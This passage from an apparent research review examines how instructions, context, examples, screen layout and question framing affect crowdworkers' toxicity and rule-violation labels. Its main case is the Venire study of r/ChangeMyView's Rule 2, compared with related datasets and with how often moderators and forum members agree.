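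A test selects workers as well as teaching them. In *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, Madhyastha, Founta and Specia (2023) admitted only crowdworkers who correctly labelled at least seven of eight example comments. A test like this excludes people who haven't read the definition, but also people who have read it carefully and interpret it differently. If agreement improves, it may be partly because the test has excluded people who would have disagreed.

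Training can also make annotators more confident without making them better judges. *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024), a study of toxic language, includes feedback from two annotators who trained for five hours on its criteria and two who did not. On a scale of one to five, the trained pair rated their confidence at 4.5 and 4, and the untrained pair at 2 and 3. With only two people in each group, the gap could easily come from differences between the individuals, and one of the trained annotators had already studied the dialect used in many of the posts.

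The other trained annotator said that the scoring guide reduced the task to judging single words, so a phrase counted as aggressive if some people saw it that way, regardless of how the writer had used it. Annotators may agree more under such a guide, but it would be a poor way to teach Rule 2, which depends on whom a word is aimed at.

### Participants, sessions and pay

Koshy and colleagues used Prolific to recruit 34 Reddit users who lived in the US, spoke English as their first language and were between 18 and 65. These participants probably knew Reddit's tone better than most crowdworkers, but the study did not require experience with r/ChangeMyView.

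Thirty-two people completed all four sessions. In each of the first three, a worker labelled 20 comments for training the model and 20 for testing it. In the fourth, a worker labelled 40 training comments. The 3,280 training comments got one label each, and the 200 test comments got ten each, three more than planned because of a technical fault.

The first session paid $7.50 and the other three paid $5 each. Workers who finished all four received another $22.50, which doubled their pay to roughly $35 an hour for about 76 minutes of work. They could also earn 10 cents for each test comment if they correctly predicted whether six other workers would largely agree about it. Workers earned nothing extra for labeling carefully, although the promised quality checks may have discouraged carelessness.

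Even well-paid workers spent an average of only 27 seconds on each comment in the second and third sessions, which took about 18 minutes for 40 comments. In that time, a worker had to read the comment, the one it answered and the original post, and in half of the cases also predict what others would think. The sample post about Taylor Swift is more than 200 words long and takes most people almost a minute to read, so workers must often have skimmed or ignored the context.

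### What the model and the workers could predict

The *Venire* model takes a comment, some of its context and the identity of a worker, and predicts how that worker would label the comment. It correctly predicted 73% of individual labels and 77% of majority labels, which are usually easier to predict because the workers' personal quirks partly cancel out.

Predicting disagreement was much harder. A comment had "high consensus" if at least five of six workers gave it the same label, and "low consensus" otherwise. The workers and the model each predicted the consensus level correctly 62% of the time. The published results imply that about 39% of the comments had low consensus, so always answering "high" would have been right about 61% of the time.

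The workers' predictions were somewhat informative. When they expected low consensus, they were right in 52% of cases, which is better than 39%, but they identified only 40% of the comments that divided their colleagues. People who apply a rule don't seem to predict well where others will apply it differently, which is a reason not to rely on annotators or moderators to report their own doubtful cases.

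Koshy and colleagues also simulated how moderators might use the model. Each case began with one worker's label. If the case went to a panel, a second worker voted, and a third broke the tie if the first two disagreed. The team counted a final decision as consistent if it matched the majority vote of everyone who had labelled the comment. The most effective version gave priority for panel review to cases where the initial label differed sharply from the model's prediction of the majority vote.

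For Rule 2, the system had to send about 60% of cases to a panel for its decisions to be roughly as consistent as if every case had gone to a panel. For the general toxicity dataset, it had to send just over 30%.

### Why the comparison does not show that rules increase disagreement

The number of panels depends on how well the model identifies the cases that need them, as well as on how much people disagree, and the two tests differed in many ways. The panel counts are therefore not enough to conclude that people disagree more when they apply a specific rule than when they rate toxicity in general. The table's share of violations for Rule 2 is calculated from the model's published accuracy, precision and recall.

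| | General toxicity | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of comments | Twitter, Reddit and 4chan | r/ChangeMyView's moderation log |
| Toxic or rule-breaking by majority vote | 21% | About 54% |
| Training comments | About 81,000 | 3,280 |
| Labels per training comment | 5 | 1 |
| Labels per test comment | 5 | 10 |

Users had reported all the Rule 2 comments, which filtered out most of the plainly harmless ones, on which almost any group of annotators would agree. The toxicity model was also trained on about 400,000 ratings, more than a hundred times as many as the Rule 2 model. Because five people rated each comment, it could learn from differences between their ratings. Koshy and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of having one label per comment from the effects of having fewer comments or a different task.

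The shares of divisive comments are not comparable either. In the toxicity dataset, 30% of comments had low consensus, meaning that five raters split three to two. The share was about 39% under Rule 2, where low consensus meant that at least two of six raters dissented. If each rater independently had an 80% chance of calling a comment hostile, five raters would split three to two about 26% of the time, while six would have at least two dissenters about 34% of the time. The same comment would therefore be more likely to count as divisive under the second definition.

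To measure the effect of the instructions, researchers would have to randomly assign workers to the Rule 2 guideline or the general toxicity question and give both groups the same comments.

### Whether annotators see the comment being answered

Annotators may also judge comments other than group insults differently in context. Researchers have tested how context affects general toxicity labels and found conflicting results on whether it makes comments seem more or less toxic.

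| Study | Comments | Context shown | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 from Wikipedia's discussion pages | Previous comment and thread title | Toxic comments rose from 4.4% to 6.4% |
| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 from news sites | Previous comment | Toxicity score fell for 24.3% of comments and rose for 9.6% |
| Madhyastha and colleagues | 1,500 from Reddit | Title and image of the post | Toxic votes rose from 33.5% to 37.9% |

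In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) gave the same 250 comments to two separate groups of crowdworkers and showed the context to only one group. Three people in each group judged each comment. With context, the combined label changed for 13 comments (5.2%), with nine becoming toxic and four non-toxic. The team reports a statistically significant increase in toxic labels, but those 13 changes are weak evidence that context makes a toxic label more likely. If context were equally likely to move a label either way, a split at least as uneven as nine to four would occur about 27% of the time.

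A larger sample in the same study provides better evidence. The team randomly chose two separate sets of 10,000 Wikipedia comments. Workers without context called 59 comments in one set toxic, while workers with context called 151 in the other set toxic.

The team also found that workers who saw several earlier comments tended to ignore the context completely. The team therefore showed them only the previous comment and the title. To force workers to read the previous comment, it asked whether that comment was more, less or equally toxic compared with the one they were judging. *Venire* had no such question, so nobody knows how often its workers read the comment above before they judged a reply.

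In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) took 10,000 of the Civil Comments and had five new annotators judge each one with the previous comment visible. The original annotators had seen each comment alone. With the previous comment visible, the share of annotators who found a comment toxic fell much more often than it rose. One comment for which it rose was "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale", which 37% of the original annotators found toxic, compared with 80% of those who saw the comment it answered. Xenos and colleagues describe the more frequent falls as consistent with their earlier study, although the toxic share had gone up in that study.

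Some of the labels would have changed even without context, because different people annotated the comments at a different time, and the number of votes per comment also differed. When the team reduced the votes to a single toxic or non-toxic label, 5.3% of the comments changed label, about the same share as in the smaller Wikipedia experiment. *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) also found that context mainly turned toxic labels into non-toxic ones, because most of the surrounding conversations were neutral or friendly.

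The effect of showing annotators the previous comment may depend on the conversation. A friendly exchange can make a rough remark look like a joke, and an insult can make the reply look like retaliation. Yue and Vance analysed the labels from the Xenos study and found that, when raters saw no context, a reply to a toxic comment was 2.48 times as likely to be labelled toxic as a reply to a non-toxic one. When raters saw the previous comment, it was 3.36 times as likely. Seeing an insult may help annotators understand the reply, or their opinion of the insult may affect how they judge the reply.

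Madhyastha and colleagues studied a different kind of context, the title and image of the post that a comment replies to. They collected 21,000 judgements of comments that moderators had removed from popular subreddits, all of them direct replies to a post, and showed the title and image to half of the annotators. Annotators with context cast more toxic votes, but the increase is hard to interpret because the question also changed. They judged the comment, title and image as a whole, and in 15.7% of their toxic judgements they found only the title or image toxic. If those judgements were excluded, about 32% of their votes would have been toxic, a slightly smaller share than among annotators without context.

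Annotators also agreed less when they could see the context. In the group of comments that the team used to compare men and women, Fleiss' kappa fell from 0.36 to 0.20 when context was visible, and it fell in the other two groups as well. Politically left-leaning and centrist annotators labelled more comments toxic with context, while the share that right-leaning annotators labelled toxic fell from 10.2% to 4.8%.

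In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) distinguish ambiguity, where each annotator is unsure, from disagreement, where annotators may be confident but differ. They had people rate the toxicity of comments with and without added context. Context reduced ambiguity by 25.7% for the most ambiguous tenth of the comments, but adding it to every comment increased disagreement by 3.54%. For the most disputed tenth, they instead had annotators discuss the comments and write new guidelines, which reduced disagreement by 11.2%.

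An annotator may need to see earlier comments to tell whether "Did you read past the headline?" is a sincere question. If two annotators have read the whole thread and still disagree about "Marxist", they need a clearer rule, though even that may not settle the disagreement. Researchers could save money by providing long context only for comments that need it, since a program can find many of these in advance. Xenos and colleagues trained one to pick 250 comments whose labels were likely to depend on context. The labels of 99 did, compared with 43 of 250 comments chosen at random.

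### Which examples annotators see

Examples show annotators what a rule means in practice, but annotators may copy features of the examples that have nothing to do with the rule. The clearest evidence comes from a related task, in which crowdworkers write test questions for language models. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined the instructions for 14 such datasets. On average, 73% of the examples in a set of instructions shared one simple word pattern, and about 60% of the questions workers wrote had the same pattern.

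In one dataset about the duration of events, all three examples in the instructions began with "how long", and so did 88% of the collected questions. Since this may just be the natural way to ask about duration, Parmar and colleagues ran a tiny experiment in which ten graduate students wrote questions with and without examples. The differences were large. "How long" appeared in 38% of the questions when the instructions had no examples and in 68% when they did. For a second dataset, whose examples often began with "What is the name", the share rose from 8% to 32%.

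Adding more examples does not necessarily solve the problem. In five of the 14 datasets, the pattern was even more common in the workers' questions than in the instructions, and these datasets had relatively many examples. Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each worker a different random selection of examples from a varied and growing collection.

It is unclear how far this applies to labelling, because annotators don't write anything and so cannot copy a phrase. But examples could still affect what they look for. In *Venire*, almost all the examples of violations concern intelligence. The guideline mentions "You're an idiot", an insult about people with glasses being stupid, a "moronic" argument and a lack of reading comprehension. Both practice comments that the moderators removed also insult someone's intelligence. The only exception is "You are bad".

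Workers who learned from these examples might quickly notice "Did you even go to school?" but be slower to object when someone mocks a user's appearance or calls them a terrible parent. Koshy and colleagues did not test this. A simple experiment would be to give half the workers examples about intelligence and the other half examples about character, then compare how they label the same comments.

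Researchers can also choose new examples for each comment. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) built a system that finds past decisions about similar comments. People marked which of these precedents were relevant, and the system based its decision on their outcomes. A comparison group saw written rules instead. Thirty-five members of three Reddit communities decided which comments to keep, and 60 people from two demographic groups rated toxicity. In four of the five groups, decisions based on precedents matched the group's own judgements 16 to 23 percentage points more often than decisions based on written rules.

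The improvement in accuracy was statistically significant only when the chosen precedents determined the result. People who looked at the precedents and then decided for themselves, as the *Venire* workers did after their practice comments, were not significantly more accurate than people who had only the rules. The system seems to have worked mainly by applying past decisions to similar comments, and much less by teaching people to judge new ones.

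## Applying a written rule or reporting one's own reaction

The crowdworkers in *Venire* applied a forum's rule, while annotators using Jigsaw's scale report their own reaction. The same reader may judge a comment differently under the two instructions. Someone tired of insults to politicians might leave a thread over "Senator X is a crook" and still correctly decide that the comment does not break Rule 2.

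### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) named the two kinds of labelling in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (NLP stands for natural language processing). In prescriptive annotation, the guideline sets out one view of what counts as hateful or rude, and annotators apply it even if they disagree with it. A company needs labels of this kind to enforce a content policy. In descriptive annotation, annotators report their own views, as in a survey, which is what a researcher needs to learn what people find hateful.

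If two annotators disagree under a prescriptive guideline, which gives them a written rule to apply, either one of them has misapplied it or the guideline has a gap, and the researchers should find out which. In a descriptive task, where annotators report their own reactions, both may have reported their views accurately. A low agreement score, such as a kappa of 0.2, would then show that people differ, but not that they worked badly. A majority label is also harder to defend in a descriptive task, because it discards opinions that the researchers set out to collect.

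By these definitions, the instructions discussed so far fall roughly into the following groups.

| Instruction | What the annotator decides | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 2 in *Venire* | Whether the comment violates a written rule | Mostly prescriptive |
| The 2004 newsgroup scheme | Whether any of the listed acts occurs | Prescriptive |
| Jigsaw's toxicity scale | Whether the comment would make the annotator leave | Descriptive |
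| Wikipedia personal attacks | Whether the comment contains a personal attack | Unclear |
| Unhealthy Comments Corpus | Whether, for example, the comment is needlessly hostile | Mixed |

The Wikipedia question is phrased as a matter of fact, but annotators must rely largely on their own idea of an attack. The questions in the Unhealthy Comments Corpus also leave a lot to the annotator's judgment. Yet Price and colleagues removed annotators who failed too many test comments, which makes sense only if those comments had right answers.

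Röttger and colleagues sorted eleven English datasets of hate speech and other abuse in the same way, and two fitted neither kind. They classed Deepak Kumar's toxicity dataset as clearly descriptive. If its labels record annotators' own opinions, the vague definition that worried Koshy and colleagues did not inflate disagreement, because people really differ that much about what is toxic. The worry is still justified for anyone estimating how often moderators would disagree about a rule.

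Dataset builders can state their choice in the documentation. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a framework for documenting crowdsourced labels, gives the example of a toxicity task with a definition close to Jigsaw's. The researchers deliberately left the definition somewhat open, told annotators to expect a variety of interpretations, and asked for their "personal best judgements". Anyone who uses those labels will know that disagreement between annotators is not necessarily a mistake.

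### What "use your best judgment" leaves open

The Rule 2 guideline asks annotators to use their "best judgment", which can mean deciding whether the rule covers an unclear case or consulting their own sense of what is rude. Applying "excessively passive-aggressive" requires some judgment, but what the forum would accept is a different standard from what the annotator would accept.

Experienced moderators also have to distinguish what a written rule says from how they react to a comment. One of the six who tried the *Venire* system admitted being more reluctant to remove a comment after disagreeing with its writer, and would send such cases to a panel to guard against bias. Another thought a comment was probably fine under Rule 2 but suspected there was some larger reason to remove it. The crowdworkers' form gave them no way to record such thoughts.

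Röttger and colleagues argue that dataset builders should choose between capturing the range of people's beliefs and applying a single policy. In their view, a dataset that falls between the two does neither and has no clear use. *Venire* complicates this argument because Koshy and colleagues needed a written rule that people would apply differently. Real moderators also work under a shared rule but don't all apply it the same way.

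Mixing the two is therefore defensible, as long as later users of the data know about it. Suppose six of ten workers decided that the Marxist comment broke the rule. The votes would look the same whether the workers were applying the forum's standard or reporting how the word struck them. If all ten were applying the standard, the other four may have made a mistake, and a researcher can reasonably take the majority label and improve the guideline. If they were reporting their reactions, the four made no mistake, and a classifier trained on the majority label will reproduce the reactions of the other six.

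Readers can tell which case is more likely only if they can see the instructions. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), an audit of how researchers reported annotation between 2018 and 2025, counts guidelines as available only if readers can get them, for example in an appendix or through a link, a standard *Venire* would meet. An informal description in the text is not enough.

### No guideline, a short definition and a detailed guideline

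To see how much the instruction matters, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 UK crowdworkers into three groups of 20 and gave them all the same 200 tweets. They chose tweets that had split earlier annotators two to one, and the majority had labelled half of these "hateful".

| Group | Instruction | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own feeling | Do you personally feel this post is hateful? | 73.9% | 0.20 |
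| Short definition | Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (one-sentence definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guideline | Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (full guideline) | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition required a post to be abusive and to target a protected group, or people for belonging to one. It did not improve agreement. Workers given this definition disagreed about much the same posts as workers who reported their feelings, which suggests that they relied on their own views instead. Agreement rose sharply with the detailed guideline.

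The three kappas are directly comparable because the published figures imply that the rarer label made up 17% to 21% of the answers in each group.

The length of the guideline may not explain the whole difference. The prompt for the detailed-guideline group also told workers that the researchers wanted objective judgements and that they should disregard their own feelings. The published prompt for the short-definition group contains no such request. Some of the rise in agreement could therefore come from that instruction, although it seems unlikely that workers would have agreed so well without criteria to follow. The experiment also shows only that the workers were consistent, which they could have been even with a bad guideline.

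An earlier experiment found that a definition alone does not help. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) asked 56 people about 20 German tweets on the European refugee crisis. A randomly chosen group saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct above every tweet. Participants decided whether each tweet was hate speech and whether Twitter should ban it, and rated its offensiveness from 1 to 6.

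| | 25 people with the definition | 31 people without it |
|---|---|---|
| Called a tweet hate speech | 32.6% | 40.3% |
| Wanted a tweet banned | 32.6% | 17.6% |
| Mean offensiveness | 3.49 | 3.42 |

Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 for all the questions. Showing participants the definition did not consistently raise it, but did change their answers about banning. Those who saw the definition gave different answers to the first two questions in only 18 of 500 cases, and Ross and colleagues conclude that these participants partly aligned their own opinion with it. A simpler explanation is that Twitter's definition lists what users may not do, so anyone who decided that a tweet met it had practically answered the question about a ban. Participants who had not seen the definition could call a tweet hate speech and still think that Twitter should leave it up, and many evidently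 did.

### How much detail helps

A detailed guideline doesn't guarantee a kappa near 0.8. Annotators for *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), a dataset of toxic language, received detailed instructions and three rounds of training, but Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was only 0.56. Alpha was higher, at 0.66, for identifying the targeted social group, perhaps because the target is often explicit in the text.

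The 2024 benchmark *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* used much more mechanical criteria. Two annotators labelled 400 tweets with only the question of whether each was toxic or offensive to guide them, and two others applied written criteria. Under these criteria, a tweet is toxic only if it is both aggressive and directed at someone else. Annotators score aggression by counting one point for an insult or swear word and half a point for an intensifier, such as a command or rhetorical question. A tweet in which someone swears at their own bad luck is therefore not toxic, however crude the wording.

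Cohen's kappa was 0.52 without the criteria and 0.75 with them, but each figure comes from a single pair of annotators. The two with criteria were both trained linguistics students, while the two without were a linguistics student and a marketing student. The linguistics student without criteria agreed more with the pair who had them (0.39 and 0.40) than the marketing student did (0.30 and 0.29), so some of the improvement may come from a shared education. All four of these values are lower than the 0.52 between the two annotators without criteria, so the criteria seem to have changed which tweets counted as toxic, as well as how consistently people applied the concept.

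A point system still leaves gaps. The benchmark defines a score of 0 as no aggression, 1 as mild and anything above 1 as intense. If "Did you read past the headline?" is a rhetorical question and has no other aggressive feature, it scores 0.5, which is between no aggression and mild. Röttger and colleagues expect any guideline to have such gaps, which they think annotators can fill only with personal judgement.

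Annotators can also read the same instructions in different ways. For *Content Moderation in Online Platforms* (Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen, 2024), the three researchers themselves marked swear words, slurs and other profanity in 209 Reddit comments. Two of them marked these words regardless of context, and agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. The third considered whether the writer meant to offend, and agreed with the others at only 0.59 and 0.57. Part of this gap arose because the third annotator also marked longer phrases. Still, if three experts who work together can interpret a simple instruction about swear words in two ways, crowdworkers are likely to differ over "rude or hostile" too.

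### Asking about features or about a violation

Many rules look like checklists. A forum might ban comments that contain threats, obscene language or negative remarks about sensitive personal characteristics, such as race or religion. It seems reasonable to have annotators report which of these a comment contains, and have a program count any comment with at least one as a violation.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this shortcut in *Judging facts, judging norms*. They took 2,000 comments from the Civil Comments dataset and collected 20 answers per comment from each of two groups. One group said whether each comment had each of the three features above, without knowing that a rule was involved. The other group read the policy, decided whether the comment violated it, and then ticked the features that justified the decision. They ran similar tests with pictures of clothes,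 meals and dogs.

People were less likely to find a violation when they judged one directly, although the two procedures should logically give the same result. For comments, the average gap was less than 8 percentage points, much smaller than for meals and dogs. For some comments the gap went the other way, so the average difference regardless of direction was about 10 points.

The evidence for comments comes from this average. When Balagopalan and colleagues tested each comment separately, the two groups differed significantly on only 3.5% of them, and a test at the usual 5% level could flag that many by chance. When they told the feature group that the aim was to find out whether comments were respectful, the share rose to about 10%, so missing context does not explain the effect.

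Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give a writer the benefit of the doubt when they have to declare a violation, because a wrong verdict, unlike a wrong description, could harm someone. Some of the gap may also come from accumulated mistakes. An annotator who answers three questions has three chances to say yes by mistake, and with an error rate of 3% on each, nearly 9% of harmless comments would count as violations.

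Their terms can be confused with Röttger's. They call the feature questions "descriptive" and the verdicts "normative", and by their definitions both of Röttger's kinds of annotation are descriptive. Annotators who report that a comment contains obscene language are not asked how they feel about it.

The choice of question also affected classifiers. For all four kinds of material, models trained on feature answers flagged acceptable items more often than models trained on verdicts. For comments, training a small language model on verdicts instead of feature answers raised its accuracy by 5.5%, while replacing it with a larger model trained on feature answers raised accuracy by only 2.1%. However, results for comments varied a lot between training runs, and the difference in accuracy was not significant in some statistical tests.

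*Venire* asked for verdicts, so its labels should suit a program that predicts decisions under Rule 2. A developer who instead used labels for whether a comment contains a personal attack would probably remove too many comments, and would also face the problem with insults to senators. But crowdworkers who judge comments under an invented policy know that their answers won't get anyone's comment removed. Moderators who deal with real users might be even more lenient, or less lenient when they are tired.

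### The layout of the labelling screen

The order and arrangement of the questions can change the labels even when the definitions stay the same. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), 917 crowdworkers labeled 3,000 tweets for hate speech and for offensive language. They all saw the same definitions and examples, but each worker used one of five randomly assigned layouts. Each tweet received three labels per layout.

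| Layout | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both categories on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

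Annotators found the least of both on the single screen, which Kern and colleagues suspect is the most common layout because it takes the fewest clicks. Some annotators may have ticked one box and moved on. Others may have thought harder about the difference between the categories because the two appeared side by side. Those who went through all their tweets twice may have been tired or bored by the second round. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

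Models trained on the single-screen labels were the worst at recognising offensive language. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on offensive tweets and on inoffensive tweets, was 0.77, compared with 0.79 to 0.80 for the other layouts. The loss was small, and no layout was best at everything. But if two datasets differed by seven percentage points in how much offensive language they contained, a reader could easily mistake this for a difference between two websites.

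The layout in *Venire* also varied, since workers had to predict their colleagues' agreement only for the test comments. Making this prediction might have pushed some workers towards the answer they expected from the majority. Koshy and colleagues did not test this, but asking for the prediction on a random half of the comments would be an easy way to check.

### From hate speech to rudeness

Röttger and Ross studied hate speech, and Kern studied hate speech and offensive language. The policy in the Balagopalan experiment covered group-related remarks, threats and obscenity, but not plain rudeness. None of these experiments tested Rule 2.

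The effects of layout and of asking for a verdict probably carry over, since they depend more on how people answer questions than on the subject. The jump from 0.15 to 0.78 is less likely to carry over, because much of the disagreement about hate speech concerns its scope, such as which groups count as protected, and a guideline can settle that with a list. Rule 2 also raises questions of scope, such as whether an insult to a senator counts. Workers who don't know the answer will disagree until someone tells them, and then they should mostly agree.

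Whether a sneer is excessive is a question of degree, and a longer guideline can only give annotators more examples to compare it with. This may be why Price and colleagues saw no improvement from fuller definitions of traits such as condescension. A detailed guideline for Rule 2 would probably raise agreement about targets a lot but agreement about passive-aggression only a little. The closest evidence from the forum itself comes from members who judged comments again after reading the rules, and is covered in the comparison of members and moderators.

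### Ranking comments instead of judging them

Annotators can compare one comment with another instead of judging how hostile each one is. Two people may disagree about whether "moronic" is hostile, but both will probably find "You're a moron" worse.

Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021) used this idea for *Ruddit*, a dataset of 6,000 Reddit comments, a quarter of them from r/ChangeMyView. Crowdworkers saw four comments at a time and picked the most offensive and the least offensive. These two choices rank five of the six possible pairs. If A is the most offensive and D the least, only the order of B and C remains unknown.

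Each comment appeared in eight different groups of four, and six people judged each group, which gives 48 judgements per comment. The score is a simple subtraction:

score = share of times chosen as most offensive − share of times chosen as least offensive

A comment that people chose as most offensive 24 times and as least offensive 6 times would score 24/48 − 6/48 = 0.375. The scale runs from −1 for the most supportive comments to 1 for the most offensive.

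Kappa is unsuitable for such data because annotators should split when two comments are about equally offensive, and this split gives the comments similar scores. Hada and colleagues therefore measured split-half reliability. They randomly divided the answers for each group of comments into two halves, calculated the scores separately from each half, and correlated the two sets. Over 100 such divisions, the average correlation was 0.88 out of a maximum of 1.

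That is a good result, but it doesn't show that individual annotators agreed. Averages over many answers can be stable even if people differ a lot, just as two large polls can both show a country evenly divided. For the same reason, a score of 0 could belong to a bland comment that nobody picked, or to one that half the annotators picked as the worst of the four and the other half as the most harmless. The dataset includes the individual answers, so researchers can tell these cases apart.

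Hada and colleagues set a mostly descriptive task. They defined offensive language broadly, including name-calling, hostility and hurtful sarcasm, and encouraged annotators to follow their instincts. But they also included questions they had answered themselves, and rejected anyone who matched fewer than 70% of those answers. This could have excluded annotators for following instincts that differed from the researchers' own.

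A ranking also doesn't show at what score a forum should start removing comments. Hada and colleagues leave that threshold to whoever uses the scores. Moderators of a children's forum and a political forum could accept the same ranking and remove very different shares of comments. To find the threshold for Rule 2, moderators would have to apply the rule to comments across the scale and see at what score they start removing them. Their past decisions are little help because Hada and colleagues skipped comments that moderators had already removed, so the r/ChangeMyView sample consists mostly of permitted comments.

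There may be no score threshold that works for Rule 2. A comment that ends "We should murder the families of terrorists", perhaps sarcastically, scores 0.5. Another, which asks someone called Kim whether signing a peace treaty is "some Hitler BS", scores 0.521. Rule 2 would allow the first as an offensive view and the second as an insult to a public figure, assuming that Kim is the North Korean leader. A curt reply that ends "So, care to answer that question again?" scores only 0.083, although it addresses another user, whom Rule 2 protects. Any threshold low enough to catch somewhat ruder replies of that kind would also catch the other two comments. To be useful for Rule 2, the ranking would have to compare how hostile each comment is to another user, and annotators would first need the rule to know who counts as a user.

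### Consistency and disagreement

For a program that helps enforce Rule 2, the case for prescriptive labels is strong. A user whose comment disappears can reasonably expect the reason to be the rule, not the mood of whoever labelled the training data. Röttger and colleagues add that a written guideline makes the standard visible, so people can object to it. In an open task, the standard is the reaction of most of the hired annotators, which isn't written down anywhere people can check.

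Following a guideline does not remove the disagreement among annotators. The 20 workers who agreed on 94% of their answers probably had feelings as varied as those of the group that agreed on 74%, but whoever wrote their guideline had already decided whose view would prevail. If the guideline overlooks that some people use a slur among themselves without malice, every annotator may repeat the mistake, and the high kappa will make the labels look correct. Prompts that draw attention to a writer's dialect can reduce one such bias but not remove it.

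Detailed rules are also hard to learn. According to Röttger and colleagues, a whistleblower shared 300 pages of Facebook's guidelines for moderators in 2021, far more than a crowdworker could learn for a short task. Descriptive annotation needs less instruction but many more people. One study they cite collected toxicity labels from 641 annotators for only 15 examples. Three or five annotators per comment cannot represent the public, and a single annotator cannot show that a comment is disputed.

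Researchers with the budget could collect both kinds of label. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) describes a task in which annotators gave the same text several labels. For the strict label, certain words were enough to make a text offensive. For a relaxed label, annotators considered whether the text could still be normal, and for a third, whether it could be normal coming from a member of the group it mentions. Researchers could likewise ask one question about Rule 2 and another about the annotator's own reaction. Kern and colleagues' findings suggest that putting the questions to separate groups would be safer than showing both on one screen.

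For the Marxist comment, having both answers would be more informative than having either alone. If most people found it rude but agreed that the rule allowed it, the forum would have to decide whether to widen the rule. If they did not mind it but could not agree on what the rule required, the moderators would need to add a sentence about political labels.

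## How far moderators, members and crowdworkers agree

Members of r/ChangeMyView broadly support Rule 2, rating it 4.1 out of 5 on average in a survey. But when two members read the same comment reported under the rule, more than a third of the time they gave opposite answers about whether to remove it.

### Members' opinions of reported comments

In spring 2022, Koshy and colleagues sent survey links to 8,376 people who had commented on the forum, and 798 completed the survey. Each member read five comments, each shown with the comment above it and the original post. They said what they would do with each comment as a moderator, and what they thought the real moderators would do. Next they tried to pick the forum's five rules from a list that included five decoys from other subreddits. On average, 82% of members recognised each real rule, and 30% wrongly picked each decoy. Finally, they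 rated the real rules, then reread the same comments and marked any rule that applied.

The members rated 1,876 comments in total. The table covers only those that users had reported and two members rated. The kappas are calculated from the published counts, with "unsure" treated as not wanting removal, as in the study's own model.

| Rule | Average support (1–5) | Comments | Pairs with opposite answers | Fleiss' kappa |
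|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: challenge the poster's view | 4.5 | 244 | 43% | −0.01 |
| 2: no rudeness or hostility | 4.1 | 238 | 37% | 0.16 |
| 3: no accusations of bad faith | 3.5 | 229 | 28% | 0.14 |
| 4: use deltas properly | 4.5 | 262 | 15% | 0.27 |
| 5: contribute something meaningful | 4.1 | 243 | 32% | 0.19 |

For Rule 2, both members would have removed the comment in 54 cases and kept it in 65. In 87, one would have removed it and the other kept it. In the remaining 32, at least one was unsure. The kappa of 0.16 means pairs agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance. For Rule 1, they did no better than chance, although it is one of the two rules most popular with members.

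Members gave these answers before the survey showed them the rules, so the kappas measure how far members agree on what the forum should remove, not how well they apply Rule 2.

### Members' opinions and moderators' decisions

Members' opinions were only loosely related to the moderators' actions. The estimated correlation ranged from 0.15 for Rule 1 to 0.45 for Rule 4, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Koshy and colleagues plot the correlation for Rule 2 but don't give the number. They write that Rule 2 fell between Rules 1, 3 and 4 on every measure.

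These figures somewhat overstate how much members differ from the moderation team. They compare members with a decision that usually came from one moderator, and if another moderator might have decided differently, that alone keeps the correlation below 1.

Members also wanted and expected fewer removals than the moderators carried out. They predicted that moderators would remove 39% of the comments reported under Rule 1, but moderators removed 80%. The gap for Rule 2 was smaller. Members' predictions correlated at 0.89 with their own preferences, so they seem to have assumed that moderators think much as they do. They have little chance to learn otherwise, because Reddit hides the text of removed comments.

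Some of the disagreement may be about the penalty. A few members suggested giving a written warning or locking the replies instead of removing the comment. Someone who thinks a comment is rude but deserves only a warning would count as disagreeing with a moderator who removed it.

There was a similar gap at Stack Overflow, where employees and moderators tended to see more problems in comments than ordinary users did, even when the company compared groups that had rated the same comments.

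### What changed when members read the rules

When members could see the rules, they marked far more violations, and their overall rate generally came closer to the moderators' removal rate. But their labels agreed with the moderators' decisions only slightly better than without the rules, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

Two groups can find the same number of violations but disagree about which comments they are. Suppose moderators remove 60 of 100 reported comments, and members mark 60 at random. On average, 36 comments will be on both lists and 16 on neither, so the groups will agree on 52 of the 100.

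Some of the extra violations may have arisen because the question changed. Members now had to decide only whether a rule applied to a comment, rather than whether the comment should be removed, and Balagopalan and colleagues found that people report more violations when they identify features than when they give a verdict. Members also had five rules to choose from, so a comment that someone had reported for rudeness could count as a violation because it added nothing to the discussion.

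The members read only the short public text of the rules. Similarly, Röttger and colleagues gave some crowdworkers a one-sentence definition of hate speech, which did not improve agreement either. The forum's full guidance might have helped more, since it covers cases that the public text leaves open, such as offensive labels.

### How often moderators disagree with each other

Before the survey, four of the forum's 19 moderators relabelled 134 comments in a pilot, with two moderators judging each comment. The two moderators disagreed on 14% of the comments, while pairs of members who rated the same comments disagreed on 28%. Koshy and colleagues give 16% for the moderators elsewhere in the paper, a difference of about three comments. If each group would have removed about half of the comments, kappa would be roughly 0.72 for the moderators and 0.44 for the members.
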